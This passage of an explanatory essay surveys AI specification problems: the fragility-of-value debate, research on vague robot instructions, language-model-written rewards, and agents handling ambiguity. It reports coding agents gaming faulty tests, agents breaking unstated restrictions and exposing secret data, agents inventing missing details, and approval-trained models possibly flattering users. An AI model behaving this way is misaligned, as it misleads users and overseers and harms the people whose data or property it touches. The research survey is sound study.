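Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, adds a reason to expect such training to work. A model learns from human writing what honesty and helpfulness are before anyone trains it to be honest or helpful, so the training can build on those concepts. Evolution, by contrast, could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. Carlsmith accepts that a model can know a concept without being motivated by it, and claims only that learning it early makes the motivation more likely.

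Carlsmith also thinks an AI's motives can be less precise than the classic arguments suggest. If a system is going to reshape the world by itself, its values may have to be exactly right. But a system that follows instructions and refuses dangerous options can have rather odd motives and still behave well, much as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes no human would. Still, he thinks it is "extremely dangerous" to rely on machines with strange motives to turn down power once they are smarter than people.

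The problem with the defenders' reply is that no developer can directly reward "doing what people intend". Training rewards what raters approve of or what passes a test, and a model can learn how that differs from what people intend. The coding agents that gamed faulty tests had been plainly told not to, and nothing suggests they misread their instructions. Still, most models follow most instructions most of the time, which Bensinger's genie would not. Whether a model does what it knows people want seems to depend mainly on how well the training reward matches the request.

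### A chatbot that buys furniture

Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is fragile. If a powerful optimiser's goal leaves out one thing people care about, the result could be nearly worthless. An optimiser whose goal omits people's dislike of boredom, for example, might repeat one excellent experience for ever.

*fragility of value vs llms*, a 2022 online discussion, began with the question of whether this claim still holds now that language models exist. Suppose developers describe a possible world to a model, ask whether people would find it more beautiful than today's, and use the answer as the objective of a more powerful system. The difference between knowing what people value and pursuing it would then not matter, because the more powerful system would be pursuing what the model knows.

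Other participants replied that a model trained to predict text may repeat the prevailing theory of what people value, even if it has learned something more accurate. Another worry was over-optimisation, in which a strong optimiser exploits any errors in the model's ratings.

One participant explained that such errors arise because people can be careless about the distinction between two things that always go together. A bad liar can avoid being caught lying only by telling the truth, so rewarding either one encourages honesty. The choice of reward starts to matter when the liar is good enough to lie without being caught. The person who had started the discussion largely accepted that the scheme might break under extreme optimisation, but replied that it might still work for less powerful systems. That fits what Gao and colleagues found about moderate optimisation.

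The discussion then turned to a customer who asks a chatbot to buy furniture she will like. Even if the chatbot knows what people generally like, it doesn't know whether she prefers leather, so it has to ask her, perhaps twenty questions about sofas alone. Most service work similarly requires learning what a particular customer wants. One participant therefore expected companies to develop systems that notice gaps in their instructions and ask about them, simply because the companies need a product they can sell.

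His opponent objected that a furniture company can list the obvious questions about style, size and price in advance, but the hard part is noticing, unprompted, that some further distinction matters, such as whether the sofa will go up a spiral staircase. He also pointed out that a weak chatbot relies heavily on other people's decisions, since it picks from sofas that people designed, on websites whose menus already show what buyers care about. A far more capable machine that designed and built the sofa itself would have to get all of those decisions right on its own. If its reward were the customer's rating after delivery, it might also find ways to raise the rating without making a good sofa.

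In 2022 both sides were guessing about what such systems would do. Researchers have since measured what people leave out of their instructions and how often agents ask about it.

### What people leave unsaid to a robot

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 household-style tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. They then measured how much of each task the 750 replies described. Every step of a task has an action, an object and a destination.

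| | One-step tasks | Tasks with three or more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 9.1 words | 15.8 words |
| Actions, objects and destinations mentioned in some way | 95% | 74% |
| Those named directly | 89% | 27% |
| Separately described actions, relative to the number of steps | 100% | 21% |

As tasks grow, people switch from listing steps to describing a result or a rule, such as sorting everything by colour, and another person has no trouble following such instructions.

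Xu and Wu tested three models that turn camera images and a written command into robot movements. Across 120 simulated tasks, they varied the wording of each command but kept the task the same. The table shows results for π0.5, the best of the three models.

| Instruction | Success | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, object and destination named | 38.0% | – |
| Things identified by position or appearance | 35.2% | 2.8 |
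| Desired result instead of the action | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| Objects or destinations left out | 26.9% | 11.1 |
| Only the purpose, such as wanting a clear table | 22.8% | 15.2 |

The robot performed fairly well when the camera could supply the missing information, as with "the bin on the left". It did much worse when it had to work out the goal. On tasks where such wording was possible, grouping several objects in one phrase lowered performance by 7.6 points, and describing them as a set, such as "all the yellow objects", lowered it by 10.4. These are the shortcuts people take most often in long tasks.

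In these cases the assumption that machines grasp what people mean is false, at least for robot arms. But the failures are mostly due to incompetence. A robot that fails to clear the table picks up the wrong object or gets stuck, whereas the systems in the classic examples find ingenious ways to score highly. Even with every detail spelled out, π0.5 failed 62 per cent of the time. Another of the models, π0-FAST, improved its success rate on multi-step tasks from 8.2 to 19.5 per cent when it received the same complete instructions one step at a time. The participants were also writing for a human reader, and might have said more to a robot.

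### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can also take over the designer's job by writing a reward function from a person's words. *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, describes a system that does this for simulated robot arms. A person watches a video of the robot and comments in her own words. One model uses the video and her earlier comments to work out what the new comment refers to. If she says "no, get it to the center", the model must recognise that "it" is the ball, that "no" rejects the robot's performance and not the goal, and that her earlier request for the ball to start further back still applies. The system then plans the task in stages, and another model writes the reward as code. The robot trains on several versions of the code, and she picks the result she likes best.

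When one person complained that the robot was much too fast, the system wrote code that subtracts 0.5 whenever the speed rises above 0.02. She had not mentioned a number, so the language model set both constants, as Wang and colleagues had set theirs for the furniture program.

The 2025 version of the paper reports tests on 116 comments in five simulated settings. Human satisfaction was 86 per cent, and on average the trained robots achieved the goal in the code 87 per cent of the time. Roboticists who read the code rated its match to the person's request at 78 per cent. These are good results for a single attempt at each comment, though choosing among several versions must have helped. The code came from GPT-4o and o1-mini, which are now old, so current models would probably do better.

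The researchers also removed the step that interprets the comment. The robots' success rate appeared to go up, but people were less satisfied with the results for most kinds of request. Without that step, the system often barely changed the old reward, which the robots could already do well on, so they succeeded at something the person had not asked for. A success rate measured against the written reward can't be used to detect that the reward is wrong.

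Some requests don't fit the usual form of a reward at all. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, point out that people often care about the order of subtasks and how a robot carries out each one. Suppose that a robot may cross the rug while vacuuming, but not on its way to water the plants. An ordinary reward *r*(*s*, *a*) depends only on the state *s* and the action *a*. If the description of the state doesn't record which chore the robot is doing, stepping onto the rug earns the same number in both cases. Qian and colleagues use two rewards instead:

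*r*_L(*s*, *o*, *a*) and *r*_H(*o*⁻, *s*, *o*)

The first reward depends on the current subtask *o*, so it can forbid the rug for one chore only. The second scores the choice of the next subtask given the previous one, *o*⁻, so it can express "water the plants before you vacuum". Together they can provably express strictly more than a single reward can. A language model writes both from a description in plain English and adds them to an existing reward for finishing the task. In the paper's experiments, the resulting agents completed their tasks and kept to people's specifications better than agents with ordinary rewards.

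Both systems make it much easier to turn a wish into code. But a learning algorithm still maximises that code, so a mistake in it can have the same effects as a human designer's mistake.

### Asking before acting

A system that understands a request well should also recognise when the request could mean several things. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this with ten models on 1,000 factual questions. More than half were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?", which depends on the year. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When they simply had to answer, none asked for clarification in more than about 5 per cent of cases, and giving them relevant documents made them ask even less. The models are old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the best), and many also called clear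 questions ambiguous. Even so, the study directly measured how often models can recognise ambiguity without acting on it. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers.

A wrong guess matters more when a system can act. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred part of the instructions for 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions for a shared folder. They ran five recent models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), with 20,160 runs in total.

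| Instructions | Agent asked | Finished the task | Finished it and kept to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

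Nobody answered the agents' questions, so asking usually meant leaving the task unfinished. The last row is the most worrying because, when the instructions omitted a restriction, agents asked least often and finished the task as often as ever, but always broke the restriction in doing so. The zero in that row is somewhat unfair, because an agent can't obey a rule it has never seen. But a careful employee might guess many of the rules, such as keeping out of files with passwords. One combination of model and harness exposed secret or internal data in 1 of 141 runs with complete instructions and in 134 of 141 when the restriction was missing.

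Agents given complete instructions kept to the rules in 98.7 per cent of runs. They nearly always respect a stated limit, unlike an indifferent genie. Like the robot that broke the vase, they fail because nobody mentioned the limit.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied what prompts coding agents to ask questions. The agents maintained software systems and received instructions such as to delete an old branch of a project. When the instruction named the exact target, 68 per cent of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds. When several targets fitted the description equally well, the figure was 9 per cent, because the agents usually picked a plausible one and went ahead. They asked questions in 1.7 per cent of runs with DeepSeek-v4 and 44.5 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's own harness, the lowest and highest rates. The harness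 also matters, as one OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's harness as in another company's.

A sensible rule is to ask when the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the harm of a wrong guess, exceeds the burden of the question. Suppose both are measured in time and a question takes one minute. A 30 per cent chance of choosing the wrong cushion, which takes two minutes to swap, loses 0.6 minutes on average, so the agent should guess. A 5 per cent chance of throwing away the wrong chair, which takes 500 minutes to replace, loses 25 minutes on average, so it should ask. Ji and colleagues' agents largely ignored how much damage a mistake would do, acting in 65.5 per cent of runs when the damage would be contained and in 64.0 per cent when it would spread to shared or live systems. They asked more when they could see a list of candidates to choose from, but not reliably more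 when the purpose was vague or the stakes were high.

Training can change this. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that learned to ask for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and it was right about whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases, clear and vague. But more questions are not always better. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, which may mean that they have stopped reading them.

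### "Arrange the furniture nicely"

Suppose the woman gives this instruction to a current model that can send commands to a competent robot. The robot would not stack the furniture in a tower, stand the bed on its end or move everything into the hallway. The designer needed a rule against each of these layouts, but the model doesn't need those rules because it has learned what rooms are for. It will probably leave the doorway clear and the wardrobe doors free to open. But if the robot trains on a reward that the model has written, a mistake in the code could bring some of the bad layouts back.

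The model can infer from "nicely" what most people like, but it can't work out from general knowledge that she reads in bed and wants the lamp on the left. It could ask, though Noh and colleagues' system left out many preferences even when it had them all in writing. If the wardrobe belonged to her grandmother and has a loose leg, she may not think to say so, and agents ask least often about unstated restrictions.

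The model can't settle disagreements in the household by understanding language better. Suppose the wife gives 9 points to a layout with the desk by the window and 4 to one with the sofa there, while her husband gives them 3 and 7. If both count equally, the desk wins 12 to 11. If his scores count double because he works from home, the sofa wins 18 to 15. In practice, only the person who types the request tells the model their preferences, so the other person's scores have a weight of zero.

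An agent with a credit card and an email account can fail in ways a formula could not, such as by ordering an unwanted sofa or arranging for someone to collect "the old chair" when there are two. Errors are also harder to spot. A user would notice a tower of furniture immediately, but a sensible-looking layout based on a wrong guess about how she lives may annoy her for months before she works out why. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), earlier studies found that agents tend to make up missing details instead of asking, so she may never learn that the model guessed. If its developers trained it on users' approval, it may well say yes when she asks whether the room looks better.
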